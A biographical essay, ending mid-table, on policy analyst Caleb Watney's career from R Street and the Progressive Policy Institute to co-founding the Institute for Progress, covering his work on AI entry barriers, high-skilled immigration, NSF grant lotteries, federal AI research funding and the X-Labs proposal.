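# Caleb Watney: a career in technology policy, from R Street to the Institute for Progress and Coefficient Giving

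## Education and first technology policy posts, to 2021

Caleb Watney is an American policy analyst who works on science, technology and innovation. He is the first managing director of public policy at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder and adviser that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving announced his arrival on 9 July 2026 in *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Before that, he co-founded and co-led the Institute for Progress (IFP), a nonpartisan think tank in Washington.

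Watney has spent nearly all his working life at think tanks, which research public policy and try to get governments to adopt their proposals. Two terms recur in his writing for them. Metascience is the study of how societies fund and organise science, and how to make it produce more. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do.

### Education, the Mercatus Center and Uber

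Watney earned a bachelor's degree in business at Sterling College in Kansas and a master's in economics at George Mason University in Virginia. According to the Mercatus Center's *Caleb Watney*, he was an MA fellow from 2015 to 2017 in the Technology Policy Program at Mercatus, a research centre at George Mason whose scholars generally favour markets over regulation.

According to a press release from the R Street Institute (2017), his next employer, Watney had also been a policy research consultant for Uber. His published biographies don't give the dates or subject of that work. Nothing on record connects it with driverless cars, which Uber was developing in those years and which became one of Watney's subjects at R Street.

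### The R Street Institute, 2017–2020

R Street is a Washington think tank that says it supports "free markets and limited, effective government". *How government can light up AI*, an article in Route Fifty, a trade publication for public officials, calls it libertarian. Watney joined full-time in May 2017 as a technology policy associate, covering autonomous vehicles, artificial intelligence, drones, robotics and medical technology, and later became a resident fellow.

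According to his R Street Institute profile, Watney's job included meeting policymakers, writing op-eds and running a monthly working group on technology policy. The profile also lists papers on telemedicine and car cybersecurity, and many submissions to government, including comments to the Department of Commerce on export controls for emerging technologies, to the Department of Transportation on automated vehicles, and to the Federal Trade Commission on consumer privacy. He also signed a coalition letter about supersonic travel.

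### The 2018 study on entry barriers in AI

His most developed work of this period is R Street's policy study no. 153, *Reducing Entry Barriers in the Development and Application of AI* (2018). Watney began with two worries that people usually discussed separately. One was that only Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple would be able to build the AI that the economy would come to depend on. The other was that AI was spreading too slowly through the rest of the economy to raise productivity. He traced both to a shortage of the inputs that any firm needs for AI. He argued that government policy made several of these inputs scarcer, and that scarcity gave an advantage to the firms that could pay most.

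He also distinguished AI development (research on better algorithms) from AI application (the use of existing systems in new industries). A shortage of specialists hurts application more, because firms assign the few they can hire to development first. Easing the shortage would therefore help start-ups compete with incumbents and help factories and hospitals use existing AI systems.

He thought skilled analysts, meaning data scientists and machine-learning engineers, were perhaps the tightest bottleneck. Specialists at the top technology firms typically earned $300,000 to $500,000 a year. American universities were training plenty of candidates, with 58,000 graduate students in computer science in 2015, 79 per cent of them international. The constraint was visas, because most international students who wanted to stay needed an H-1B, a temporary work visa with an annual cap. Applications had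 reached the cap for 16 years running, and in the most recent years there were about twice as many applications as places.

The visa system also burdened small firms more than large ones. Sponsoring a worker cost around $5,000 in legal and other fees, start-ups had no specialists to handle the paperwork, and a foreign employee whose start-up failed could lose the right to work in the country. Watney cited draft research by Michael Roach and colleagues, who had surveyed doctoral students in science and engineering. Foreign students were 45 per cent more likely than American ones to be interested in a start-up job before they graduated, but 50 per cent less likely to work in one afterwards. He proposed expanding and simplifying the H-1B or creating a new visa for technical workers.

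His slower remedy for the same shortage was a tax change. A company could deduct the full cost of a robot, but it could deduct training only within limits, and not at all if the training qualified the worker for a new trade. Employers already had a reason to train too little, since a newly trained specialist can leave for a competitor. Watney wanted the full cost of training to be deductible, so that a manufacturing plant's owner could deduct a six-month machine-learning course for her IT staff just as she would deduct machinery.

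The incumbents had an advantage in data because their services produce a stream of consumer information that a start-up cannot copy. Watney thought this advantage was real but limited, since each additional record improves a model's predictions by less than the one before, and a small firm with an adequate dataset and a better algorithm can sometimes win. So he looked for data that policy was keeping out of use. He argued that cities and agencies should, by default, publish their unreleased records on traffic, electricity and business development. He cited the precedent of weather-satellite data, around which a multi-billion-dollar industry had grown. He also wanted health data to be easier to share, with privacy safeguards, and regarded HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, as an obstacle.

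Copyright was the harder case because no clear rule settled whether training a model on protected works was fair use, the doctrine in American law that allows some copying without permission. Watney expected that a start-up wanting to learn dialogue from fifty years of Hollywood scripts would avoid the legal risk and use worse material. He asked for further study and a clarification of the law, which he plainly hoped would favour training. He gave little space to authors' objections. When the Authors Guild objected to Google researchers training a conversational program on 11,000 free e-books, he reported the complaint without answering it. As the Google example shows, a looser rule would help incumbents as well as newcomers. Watney argued, about datasets generally, that small firms gain more at the margin because they have less data of their own.

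Specialised hardware worried Watney least. Chips designed for one task were outperforming general-purpose ones, and training a model could require different chips from running it, which raised the fixed cost of entry. The main policy threat to supply was trade conflict with China. Much chip production was in Taiwan and China, and Apple, Google and Nvidia could bring some of it home, but a start-up could not. Cloud computing helped small firms by letting them rent specialised chips by the month instead of buying them. He mainly wanted government to avoid unsettling the supply chains, and to avoid strict privacy laws or rules that force companies to keep data inside a country. However, the firms renting out the chips were Amazon and Google, two of the four whose power had prompted the study. Watney relied on their rivalry to keep the arrangement healthy.

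### Why he put entry before antitrust

Watney argued that starting with antitrust was riskier than lowering entry barriers. If critics of the large technology companies were right, breaking the companies up would bring more innovation in the long run. If the critics were wrong, a break-up would damage the small group of leading firms that, by the evidence he cited, produce most of the economy's productivity gains. Lower entry barriers would help either way. Inefficient incumbents would lose ground to better firms, efficient ones would survive, and AI would develop and spread faster in both cases. Watney did not rule out antitrust, but he called lower barriers the "first line of defense" and thought they would leave a smaller problem for any later enforcement.

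The productivity evidence is weaker support than it looks, because it shows that the leading firms pull ahead of the rest but not whether splitting them would stop this. The comparison also assumes that waiting does little harm, and the House antitrust subcommittee heard the case against that assumption on 16 July 2019. In his opening statement, printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Online Platforms and Market Power, Part 2* (2020), chairman David Cicilline said that the largest technology firms had bought more than 436 companies in a decade and that antitrust enforcers had challenged none of the purchases. He spoke of a "kill zone" around the four giants, in which investors would not fund a challenger. A start-up with enough engineers, data and rented chips may still sell itself to Google, and none of Watney's remedies addresses that.

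Watney sent the subcommittee his own statement, *Testimony on Online Platforms and Market Power, Part 2* (2019). He attached a copy of the study, repeated its argument, and extended its remedies from AI to the whole technology sector. He set aside whether the companies had market power and whether they were abusing it, the questions on which Cicilline's case depended.

Developments since 2018 support part of the argument. The strongest publicly available models in late 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and only Google was on Watney's list of four. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so newcomers have joined the leaders, as Watney hoped and the more pessimistic critics doubted they would.

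It is much less clear that his remedies had anything to do with it. Visa policy has been moving the other way. The Institute for Progress' *High-Skilled Immigration* page has analyses of a proposed $100,000 fee on STEM OPT, which lets foreign science and engineering graduates work in the United States after their degrees, and of a proposed $103,000 H-1B fee. Either fee would be about twenty times the sponsorship cost that Watney complained about in 2018.

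Three companies is also a small number. The newcomers among them needed computing power on a scale that very few firms can pay for, and they got it with backing from established giants, Microsoft for OpenAI and Amazon and Google for Anthropic. Watney was right that renting would let new firms in, but he did not foresee how much the price of computing would limit their number or how closely it would tie them to the incumbents.

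### The Progressive Policy Institute, 2020–2021

Watney moved from R Street to the Progressive Policy Institute (PPI) in the second half of 2020. *The Atlantic* published his essay "America's Innovation Engine Is Slowing" on 19 July, according to ArtsJournal's *The Drivers Of American Innovation Are Slowing* (2020). MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Best of This Week* quoted the essay and identified him by his R Street title. PPI was publishing his work by 24 November, and he became its director of innovation policy.

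PPI is a centre-left think tank with long-standing ties to the moderate wing of the Democratic Party. In its year-end message for 2020, it welcomed Joe Biden's coming presidency and offered to help the new administration (Progressive Policy Institute, 2020). R Street favours limited government, whereas PPI favours an active government that is not hostile to business. The two held similar views on large technology companies, so Watney could move to PPI without giving up his position on antitrust. When the House antitrust subcommittee ended its investigation in 2020 with a call to break up the platforms, PPI objected in a newsletter that almost all other large retailers also owned a platform and sold on it, and did so well (Progressive Policy Institute, 2020).

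His first piece there was an essay, *Cracks in the Great Stagnation* (2020). The "Great Stagnation" is the economist Tyler Cowen's name for the slow productivity growth in rich countries since about 1970. Watney gathered signs that it might be ending, such as mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, driverless taxis in Arizona, and a 90 per cent fall in the price of solar power over ten years. He relied on a few months of announcements rather than productivity figures, and said that some of these advances would never show up in growth statistics. He also named ways he could be wrong; for example, driverless cars might always need a human at the wheel.

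He took the subject further in *Caleb Watney on Cracks in the Great Stagnation*, an episode of the Mercatus podcast Macro Musings. The host, David Beckworth, raised the finding by Nick Bloom and colleagues that new ideas are getting harder to find, so that slower growth may be inevitable. Watney thought this plausible, but only for science as universities now run it. He said researchers have incentives to produce incremental work, and hardly anyone had experimented with other ways of awarding tenure and promotion. He wanted such experiments before "declaring defeat". His argument was in effect about metascience, which the 2018 study had not touched on.

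Watney's work on immigration changed little after he left R Street. In February 2021 he published a report with Doug Rand and Lindsay Milliken of the Federation of American Scientists on a little-known immigration rule for entrepreneurs. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Opportunity for Biden Administration to Boost Jobs and Economic Growth* (2021) says the rule could create up to a million jobs. That July, as Congress debated large increases in science funding, Watney and Divyansh Kaushik, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, made a fuller case for immigration in *Attracting (and Keeping) the Best and the Brightest*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*. They argued that more money for research would achieve most if the number of scientists grew with it.

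They asked for two changes in the law:

- Foreigners who earn doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics at American universities should be exempt from the annual caps on green cards, which confer permanent residence. They could then apply on graduation instead of waiting for years, during which it is hard to change employers or start a company.
- Founders should have a visa of their own. An H-1B holder must be an employee whom somebody can dismiss, which in effect excludes a person who runs the company. The International Entrepreneur Rule already admitted founders with at least $250,000 from a qualified American investor, for a renewable term of two and a half years, but it rested on executive power alone. The Trump administration had frozen it and the Biden administration had revived it. A statute would stop a later president from freezing it again.

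Kaushik and Watney supported this by noting that immigrants made up 18 per cent of the workforce, had won 39 per cent of the country's Nobel Prizes in science, and had founded more than half of its billion-dollar start-ups. These figures show how much the country gains from the people it admits, but Kaushik and Watney did not estimate how many more would come or stay under the new rules. They also drew on Roach's research into foreign graduates and start-ups, which Watney had used in 2018. At R Street, Watney had mostly asked government to remove obstacles, but here he assumed that federal research needed significant new public investment.

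Marketplace (2021), a business radio programme, interviewed him about the article in July 2021 and still identified him by his PPI title. He left PPI to found IFP with Alec Stapp, and the two became co-CEOs.

### Government service

None of these posts was in government. Coefficient Giving's *Caleb Watney*, his current official biography, lists only think tanks and Mercatus before 2026, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Caleb Watney* gives the same sequence. The congressional records that name him show him submitting documents as an outsider.

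Watney did not speak at the House hearing of July 2019, although R Street calls his statement for it "testimony". The official record of the House Judiciary Committee lists ten witnesses, four from the technology companies and six outside experts, and Watney is not among them. His text appears in a separate list of letters and statements, as "a statement for the record" that Cicilline entered. He addressed another statement, *Google and Censorship through Search Engines* (2019), to a Senate subcommittee on the same day. R Street lists that one under "comments", which suggests that it too was a written submission.

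*Attracting the Best and the Brightest* (Kaushik and Watney, 2021), the immigration article, reached Congress in a similar way. It is among the House Judiciary Committee's meeting documents for 13 July 2021, the day after the journal published it. His comments to federal agencies do not amount to employment either, since anyone may file them. He testified to the House in 2023 as co-CEO of IFP.

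## Founding and running the Institute for Progress, 2021–2026

Like Watney, Alec Stapp earned a master's in economics at George Mason and held a graduate fellowship at the Mercatus Center. He then worked at the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, and joined the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) in March 2019, according to ICLE's *Alec Stapp*. He later became director of technology policy at PPI, where Watney joined him in 2020.

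By then Watney and Stapp had written a paper together. In spring 2020, when Stapp was at PPI and Watney was still at R Street, they worked out how the country could get masks to everyone instead of rationing them. Stapp said on Tech Refactored, a University of Nebraska podcast, that they did not trust government to manufacture masks well, and did not expect companies to build factories when nobody knew how long the pandemic would last. So they proposed letting more kinds of company make masks and having the federal government promise in advance to buy them. They did not get the policy they wanted, but much of IFP's later work also combines deregulation with public spending.

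Stapp told the political writer Richard Hanania, in *Thinking About Influence in DC*, that he and Watney had talked for a couple of years about how they would run their own organisation. Their main complaint was how donors pay for think tanks. Foundations and companies usually give through programme managers, who must show their bosses something for the money. Think tanks therefore commit to a 40-page paper a year ahead, or hold a webinar that few people watch, whether or not either affects a law. In *Alec Stapp*, an early 2022 interview on the podcast Then Do Better, Stapp added that the old institutes keep their donors through familiarity, employ dozens of communications staff, and publish long PDFs while the people they want to reach are on Twitter.

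Watney said on Razib Khan's podcast *Unsupervised Learning* that another reason to start a new organisation was that it would have no legacy baggage and could talk to both Republicans and Democrats.

Published dates for the founding range from January 2021 to January 2022. Stapp told Hanania that he and Watney decided in the summer of 2021 to go ahead, and Open Philanthropy made its first grant that October. IFP's own biographies therefore give 2021. McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on progress* gives January 2022, the date of the public launch. The notes to Khan's podcast give "January of 2021", probably a mistake for 2022, since Watney was still at PPI well into 2021.

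### The launch essay

IFP opened on 20 January 2022 with an essay by its founders, Watney and Stapp, *Progress Is a Policy Choice* (2022). They wrote that productivity growth had been declining since the 1970s, that a subway extension in New York cost up to 15 times as much per kilometre as one elsewhere, and that American life expectancy had stalled even before the pandemic. They also saw promise in mRNA vaccines, AI models for molecular biology, commercial rockets and geothermal energy, and blamed American institutions for the gap between that promise and the country's recent record. Over fifty years, they argued, the country had added more points at which somebody could veto a project, neglected state capacity, and let politics polarise. They noted that the government that reached the moon in 1969 had botched the production of simple diagnostic tests in the pandemic.

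If institutions were the problem, policy could help in two ways. It could remove obstacles, such as rules that favour oil and gas drilling over geothermal drilling on public land. It could also speed up innovation, through either "push" (paying for research in advance, through grants) or "pull" (promising a reward for a result). One kind of pull is the advance market commitment, in which a government agrees to buy a product before anyone has made it. Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme for Covid vaccines, had used one, and Watney and Stapp thought governments should use many more. They overstated one example when they asked why no new nuclear plant had opened since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work in 1975. Stapp explained on Tech Refactored that reactors had opened after that date, but their owners had applied to the commission's predecessor.

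Watney and Stapp argued that progress was possible despite gridlock in Washington. They drew on "Secret Congress", an idea from the writers Simon Bazelon and Matt Yglesias, which holds that bills are most likely to pass when they get little attention, because neither party has made them a test of loyalty. In Donald Trump's first term, for example, Congress banned surprise medical bills and put $35 billion into clean-energy research. Watney and Stapp compared the parties to teams in a tug-of-war and proposed pulling the rope sideways. They also wanted to work with federal agencies, which make thousands of significant decisions a year with far less publicity than Congress. They thought even a small chance of improving a trillion-dollar bill was worth a good deal of effort.

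The essay ended with the case for concentrating on the United States. Early choices about a technology constrain later ones, so it matters where people develop it first. Watney and Stapp argued that only the United States combines a large population, openness to immigrants and liberal democracy. Canada and Australia are too small to steer world science. Immigrants make up less than 1 per cent of the population in China and India. Germany comes closest, but has only a quarter of America's population.

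The diagnosis is the weakest part of this argument. Productivity growth has slowed across the rich world, including in countries that build subways cheaply, so American veto points cannot be the whole explanation. Watney and Stapp also treated the rising cost of scientific discoveries as a sign that science funding had gone wrong. The same trend would appear if ideas were getting harder to find. Watney had discussed that possibility on Macro Musings, but he and Stapp left it out of the essay. Still, many of the reforms, such as cheaper subways and quicker approval of medical tests, would be worth having whatever caused the slowdown.

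### Who ran what

IFP started with three subjects: metascience, immigration and biosecurity. It later widened biosecurity into biotechnology, and added infrastructure and emerging technology. According to IFP's biography of Watney, he oversaw the metascience, high-skilled immigration and emerging technology teams until 2026, when he left but kept a seat on the board.

IFP has published no matching list for Stapp. By elimination, he ran biotechnology and infrastructure, which fits his writing, since nine of the twelve pieces listed in Institute for Progress' *Alec Stapp* are on those two subjects. The division was not strict. Stapp's twelve pieces also include a case for high-skilled immigration reform. Watney's list has nine pieces on metascience, three on emerging technology and none on immigration, although he had written about visas since 2018. Jeremy Neufeld, the director of immigration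 policy, ran the immigration work day to day. Heidi Williams, an economist, became director of science policy in June 2022.

### Choosing issues

IFP picks its subjects with a test from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. According to its *Team* page, an issue should be important (success would matter), tractable (there is a chance of progress now) and neglected (few others are working on it). Staff also use the test to choose what to work on within a subject. For example, IFP favours clarifying the rules of an underused visa over joining the long campaign for comprehensive immigration reform.

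The test leaves a lot of room for judgement. Stapp told Hanania that immigration was less tractable than the other two starting subjects, but that IFP included it because it was so important. Housing and transport were important too, but IFP left them out at first because it lacked a clear path to success.

To make progress on immigration easier, IFP focused on skilled workers, whom most Republican voters were willing to admit in larger numbers, and on steps the president could take without Congress. Stapp pointed out that a Democratic administration need not worry much about provoking the right, an advantage that ended when the administration did. By May 2026, according to the Institute for Progress's *IFP Update* (2026), two Republicans, Representative Glenn Grothman and Senator Tom Cotton, were announcing a bill with a supportive quotation from Neufeld. The bill would end a payroll-tax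 exemption for OPT, the post-degree work programme, which IFP estimated would raise $27–36 billion over a decade. It would also make foreign graduates more expensive to employ, even though IFP had set out to attract them.

### Counterfactual impact and work with Congress

IFP aims for counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and tries not to treat published papers as success. This is a better goal, but it is very hard to apply. A clause in a spending bill usually has several advocates, and a congressional aide might have added it anyway. Stapp called policy impact "extremely hard to measure". IFP does much of its work in private and often alongside other think tanks, so outsiders can seldom tell how much credit it deserves for a result.

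Most of that private work is with congressional aides. Stapp told Hanania that Congress now does much of its legislating through a few huge bills it must pass each year, such as the spending and defence bills. Aides to the committees and party leaders draft the text. Senior aides have a decade or more of experience, but the typical aide is about 25, overworked and modestly paid. IFP offers them what political scientists call a legislative subsidy, which is free expertise and time to help aides pursue goals they already have.

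At IFP, the person who wrote a proposal also promotes it and presents it on Capitol Hill. Stapp argued on Then Do Better that aides would rather talk to the researcher than to a government-affairs officer, and that authors are the best publicists for their own work. A think tank can then do without large communications and outreach departments and pay its researchers more. But this approach needs people who are each skilled in research, writing and persuasion, and Stapp admitted that they are hard to find.

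Under this method, Stapp wanted an idea to get a moderate amount of attention, mainly from aides and journalists on Twitter. If too few people have heard of it, negotiators drop it when they cut a bill down, but if it reaches cable news, one party may turn against it. Hanania objected that this fits poorly with democratic ideals, since it assumes that good policy depends on most voters not noticing. Stapp acknowledged the tension but replied that much popular anger is stirred up in bad faith, and that most Americans would support something like pandemic prevention if somebody explained it to them. That may well be true of pandemics, but it is a weaker defence on immigration, where, as Stapp noted, the minority who object often care more about the subject than the majority who don't.

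### Working with both parties

Watney discussed think tanks and partisanship with Max Bodach of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) on the podcast ChinaTalk on 16 April 2026. The programme's notes describe both organisations as part of a "new breed" of think tank. He and Bodach also discussed the faults of project-based funding and the case for researchers doing their own outreach. FAI is openly conservative and tries to build a broad coalition on the right, whereas IFP is cross-partisan by design. The notes describe IFP's approach as pulling the rope sideways, a metaphor IFP had used in its launch essay four years earlier.

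A conservative group can expect a hearing from a Republican government and can join in the party's arguments, but it is likely to lose access when Democrats win. IFP should lose less access when power changes hands, but it has to stay out of fights that would lose it the trust of one side. IFP and FAI are still allies, and FAI's Zachary Graves has served on IFP's board.

### Staff and funding

IFP grew from four people in a shared workspace in early 2022 to 35 people by May 2026. In that month's newsletter, it announced a new director of metascience, Jenn Gustetic, who had come from NASA, and advertised for a software engineer at a salary of up to $245,000.

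The Institute for Progress names the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures, Open Philanthropy and the Smith Richardson Foundation among its supporters. It takes no donations from corporations or foreign governments. The "vast majority" of its money is unrestricted, so the staff can drop a planned paper and take up something more urgent. An exception was a $248,730 grant in 2023 to link federal agencies with researchers who study science. The Sloan Foundation's *Institute for Progress* lists Watney as the grant's investigator.

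Open Philanthropy has been by far IFP's largest known donor. Its first grant, in October 2021, was $2,215,000 over a year and a half (Open Philanthropy, *Institute for Progress*). That figure includes a later increase, since EA Forum's *Institute for Progress* listed the grant at $1.6 million in July 2022. The second round, in March 2023, was $7.8 million over three years (Good Ventures, *Institute for Progress*), which Open Philanthropy later raised to three grants totalling $9,341,660. The two rounds come to about $11.6 million. *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund* (Berger and Reid, 2025) says that Open Philanthropy was a founding donor of IFP and had granted over $20 million for innovation policy since 2021, so IFP had received roughly half of that money.

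IFP's tax filings, as compiled in Grantable's *Institute for Progress*, give a sense of proportion:

| Year | Revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $970,114 | $1,201,769 |
| 2023 | $8,198,072 | $3,079,238 |
| 2024 | $1,075,917 | $3,597,698 |

Charities usually record the full amount of a multi-year grant in the year the funder promises it, which probably explains the jump in 2023. If so, nearly all of that year's revenue came from Open Philanthropy.

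According to the EA Forum, IFP's early donors also included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave $480,000 through its charitable arm, the Future Fund. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

### Criticism

The sharpest published criticism of IFP concerns its donors and allies, and comes from the Revolving Door Project, a progressive group that monitors corporate influence on government. In November 2024 its researcher Dylan Gyauch-Lewis wrote in The American Prospect about the "abundance agenda", a loose movement to build more housing, energy and other goods by removing barriers to supply. IFP had co-hosted the movement's conference that year. Gyauch-Lewis accused IFP of having "a bevy of corporate ties" and cited $110,000 it received in 2022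 from FAI, which got its first funding from the industrialist Charles Koch.

That gift equalled about a ninth of IFP's revenue for the year. Because FAI is a non-profit, accepting the gift did not break IFP's rule against corporate donations. The rule covers only direct gifts from companies, so it does not exclude people who made their fortunes in technology, such as the Collisons or Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose wealth funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Nobody has shown that these donors changed any of IFP's proposals. Unrestricted grants give a donor less say over any one paper, but an organisation that depends so heavily on a single funder still has reason to keep that funder satisfied.

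The Revolving Door Project returned to the subject in *Who is Behind the Growing Abundance Movement?* (2025). Its researcher Henry Burke complained that most supporters of abundance were comfortable sharing a movement with groups backed by technology magnates, oil barons and Trump supporters. He attacked the movement as a whole, not IFP in particular.

IFP does not appear to have replied to either piece, though its published rule on donations partly answers the first. The closest thing to a reply about its politics came earlier, in 2022, when the host of Tech Refactored asked Stapp whether IFP was one more "neoliberal" think tank. He declined to choose a label. He said that IFP was nonpartisan, that he and Watney had worked for groups on both the centre right and the centre left, and that they planned to work with politicians of both parties.

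## Proposals on science funding and AI research, 2022–2026

Watney's own proposals at IFP dealt mainly with how the government chooses research to fund and what AI research it should pay for. Most of IFP's work on chip exports, housing and visas in these years came from his colleagues.

### The lottery plan of 2022

In February 2022, two weeks after IFP opened, Watney and three co-authors proposed that the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research across the sciences, award some grants at random. Congress was then reconciling two bills that would give NSF billions of dollars more. *Piloting and Evaluating NSF Science Lottery Grants* (Sharma, Watney and colleagues, 2022) also called for a test of whether NSF chooses grants well.

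NSF relies on peer review, in which other scientists score each proposal. Sharma and colleagues cited evidence that reviewers struggle to tell good proposals apart. NSF had rated nearly 70 per cent of proposals as equally meritorious but funded only a third, and when a second set of experts reviewed the same proposals, about a quarter of the decisions changed. Scientists spent an average of 116 hours on each proposal and submitted 2.3 proposals for every award, or about 270 hours per grant.

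The plan was for a "second chance" lottery. Peer review would go on as before, and a rejected proposal would enter the draw if it met three conditions:

- Its review score was above a minimum that NSF would set.
- It asked for no more than twice the median request in its field, so that the money would cover more grants and give a larger sample.
- An NSF programme officer judged that it was still timely.

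NSF would hold a lottery in each of three years, and could refuse a winner only for fraud, abuse or something equally serious. It would then compare the winners' results, backgrounds, locations and institutions with those of scientists chosen by reviewers. If the two groups did equally well, NSF was probably sorting proposals more finely than it needed to. If the lottery winners did worse, peer review was improving the selection. If younger scientists from unusual backgrounds won more often in the lottery and did just as well, reviewers were probably treating them unfairly. NSF would report to Congress after each lottery and, within three years of the last one, advise on whether to make the scheme permanent.

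This design would test peer review only near the cut-off, because the weakest proposals would never enter the draw and the reviewers' favourites would already have grants. Three years is also a short time to judge basic research. The lottery would not save applicants work, since they would all still write full proposals, though more of those proposals would lead to a grant.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote that grant-seeking takes up nearly 45 per cent of top researchers' time. Watney later used a similar figure, once for "paperwork and other administrative tasks" and once for grant writing alone. The survey behind these figures covered everything that federal grants require, including reports and safety rules, so better ways of choosing grants could recover only part of that time.

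In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress told NSF to consider alternatives to its usual methods, and NSF later made an agreement with IFP to design and run experiments. One of them, according to rebuilding.tech's *Experimenting with NIH Funding*, tests "golden tickets", which let a single enthusiastic reviewer get a proposal funded. Like a lottery, a golden ticket bypasses panel consensus, but it still relies on an expert's judgement.

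### The 2023 testimony on AI

Watney testified to two subcommittees of the House Science Committee on 18 October 2023. The committee's *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* (2023) lists the other witnesses as Elham Tabassi of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the linguist Emily Bender, and Michael Kratsios of Scale AI. Kratsios later became President Trump's science adviser.

Watney (2023), in *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?*, asked why the government should pay for AI research at all when companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars. He answered that companies neglect some of the research the public needs. They put less effort into understanding how a model makes decisions than into finding commercial uses for it, and they publicise the tests on which their own models do best. He asked for federal money in four areas:

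- **Interpretability**, the study of how AI systems produce their outputs. He wanted an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project.
- **Defensive cybersecurity**, including ways to keep a model encrypted while it is running, and AI that finds and repairs software flaws.
- **Benchmarks**, or standard tests. He wanted more tests of real-world tasks, and public leaderboards like the one the government runs for face recognition.
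- **Privacy-preserving machine learning**, which lets developers train models without seeing the sensitive data they learn from.

Watney said that public concern about bias, inaccuracy and lack of transparency in AI was "entirely justified". He also thought small groups might use AI to paralyse regional electricity grids or hospital systems. He quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had admitted that a foreign government could steal the company's models if it made that a top priority. Watney did not ask Congress to license or restrict AI models. He argued that "governance is downstream of technological feasibility", meaning that lawmakers can set only the standards that engineers know how to meet, so better research would make the trade-offs in regulation less severe.

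The case for public money is strongest for benchmarks, because the public has little reason to trust a company that grades itself. It is weaker for interpretability, because the early breakthrough Watney cited came from Anthropic and companies have commercial reasons to find out why their models fail. They may still spend too little on it, but he gave no figures to show this. His principle about governance also has exceptions. American limits on car exhaust in the 1970s came before most manufacturers could meet them, and pushed the industry to adopt the catalytic converter.

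Watney also made practical suggestions, such as shared computing for academics and joint funds with companies and charities. The suggestion that mattered most later was that the committee press agencies to use Other Transaction Authority, a legal power to make agreements outside the normal rules for grants and contracts. NSF had just received this power.

### Why American science should take more risks

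Watney wrote again about how grants are chosen in a March 2025 New York Times essay, which IFP republished that August (Institute for Progress' *American Science Should Take a Lot More Risks* (2025)). Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency was then cutting staff at NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of medical research. Watney opposed the cuts but did not defend the system they were damaging.

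His main example was Katalin Karikó, whose work on messenger RNA led to Covid vaccines and a Nobel Prize. In the 1990s, NIH reviewers repeatedly rejected her grant applications and her university demoted her. Watney thought this had delayed the work by a decade. He compared research funding to an investment portfolio, where returns matter more than low costs. He wrote that an NIH plan to cap overhead payments to universities would cut biomedical research by $4 billion a year. He suggested golden tickets, faster grants, fewer research regulations, and applications that begin with a two-page pitch instead of a 50-page proposal. He also wanted NIH to fund whole organisations.

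Karikó's story shows that reviewers can make a serious mistake, but not how often they do, because people rarely write about the unlikely ideas that were rejected and would have failed. The 2022 lottery would have produced some evidence on this by funding a random sample of rejected work.

Experimental History's *Who's got the guts to go to the moon?* raises a different objection, arguing that science lacks seriousness more than it lacks risk-taking. On this view, a funder should first ask whether an applicant sincerely wants to find something out or only wants to produce papers. If that is right, golden tickets will do little good when given to reviewers who got their positions by producing papers.

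### The June 2025 blueprint for AI research

In April 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, by then led by Kratsios, asked for advice on a national plan for AI research. IFP replied with *Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025). IFP lists it among Watney's works, although many of its projects came from other people.

The blueprint extends the argument of his testimony. Markets will be slow to supply some of AI's benefits, such as automatic checks of published studies or trials of medicines that nobody can patent. Companies also have too little reason to prevent some of its dangers, because most of the harm would fall on other people. The government should therefore fund protective technology before the dangerous kind arrives, including AI-assisted vaccine research before AI can help engineer biological weapons, and automatic repair of vital software before AI surpasses human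 hackers.

The proposals included a $350 million database of peptides for finding new antibiotics, ways to verify where exported AI chips are, and a Defense Department computing cluster for testing security. The cluster would help data centres withstand routine attacks by the most capable states, a level of security that no AI training centre had reached.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposed another "Human Genome Project" for AI interpretability, this time funded through prizes and advance market commitments. It reasoned that because researchers disagree about which methods will work, the government should pay for results and let researchers compete using different methods. However, a prize needs a test for deciding who has won, and researchers also disagree about what counts as understanding a model. IFP suggested that defence and intelligence agencies write the requirements, which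 would provide a test, though perhaps a narrow one.

The blueprint omits bias and fairness, which Watney had raised in 2023, and covers China and biological weapons at much greater length. His audience had changed from a congressional committee to the Trump White House, so his views may have changed less than his presentation of them. In both documents the danger comes mostly from people who misuse, steal or sabotage AI. Neither gives much space to AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, which is what many AI safety researchers fear most.

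### X-Labs

The blueprint's first proposal was X-Labs, Watney's plan for government to fund whole research organisations. His earlier *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding* had proposed at least 20 labs for scientific research in general. In August 2025, he raised the number to 25 and rewrote the argument to focus on AI in the Institute for Progress's *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs*.

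The paper starts with the R01, the standard NIH grant, which typically pays one lead scientist about $600,000 a year for three to five years to carry out a project described in advance. (The June blueprint mistakenly gave $600,000 as the total.) Watney thought R01s were unsuitable for large AI projects for three reasons. Training a major scientific model can cost far more than a whole R01. The work requires biologists, machine-learning researchers and software engineers working together full-time, but university labs depend on students and junior researchers who soon move on. And teams often can't know at the start which direction will be best, so a fixed plan hinders them.

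Watney argued that larger federal grants have the same fault. Applicants for NSF and NIH centres must list their projects in advance, and a centre often becomes an administrative umbrella for work its professors were already doing.

Under X-Labs, an agency would choose an organisation and give it $10–50 million a year for seven years, and the organisation would decide how to spend the money. There would be four kinds of award:

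| Award | What it would fund | Models |
|---|---|---|
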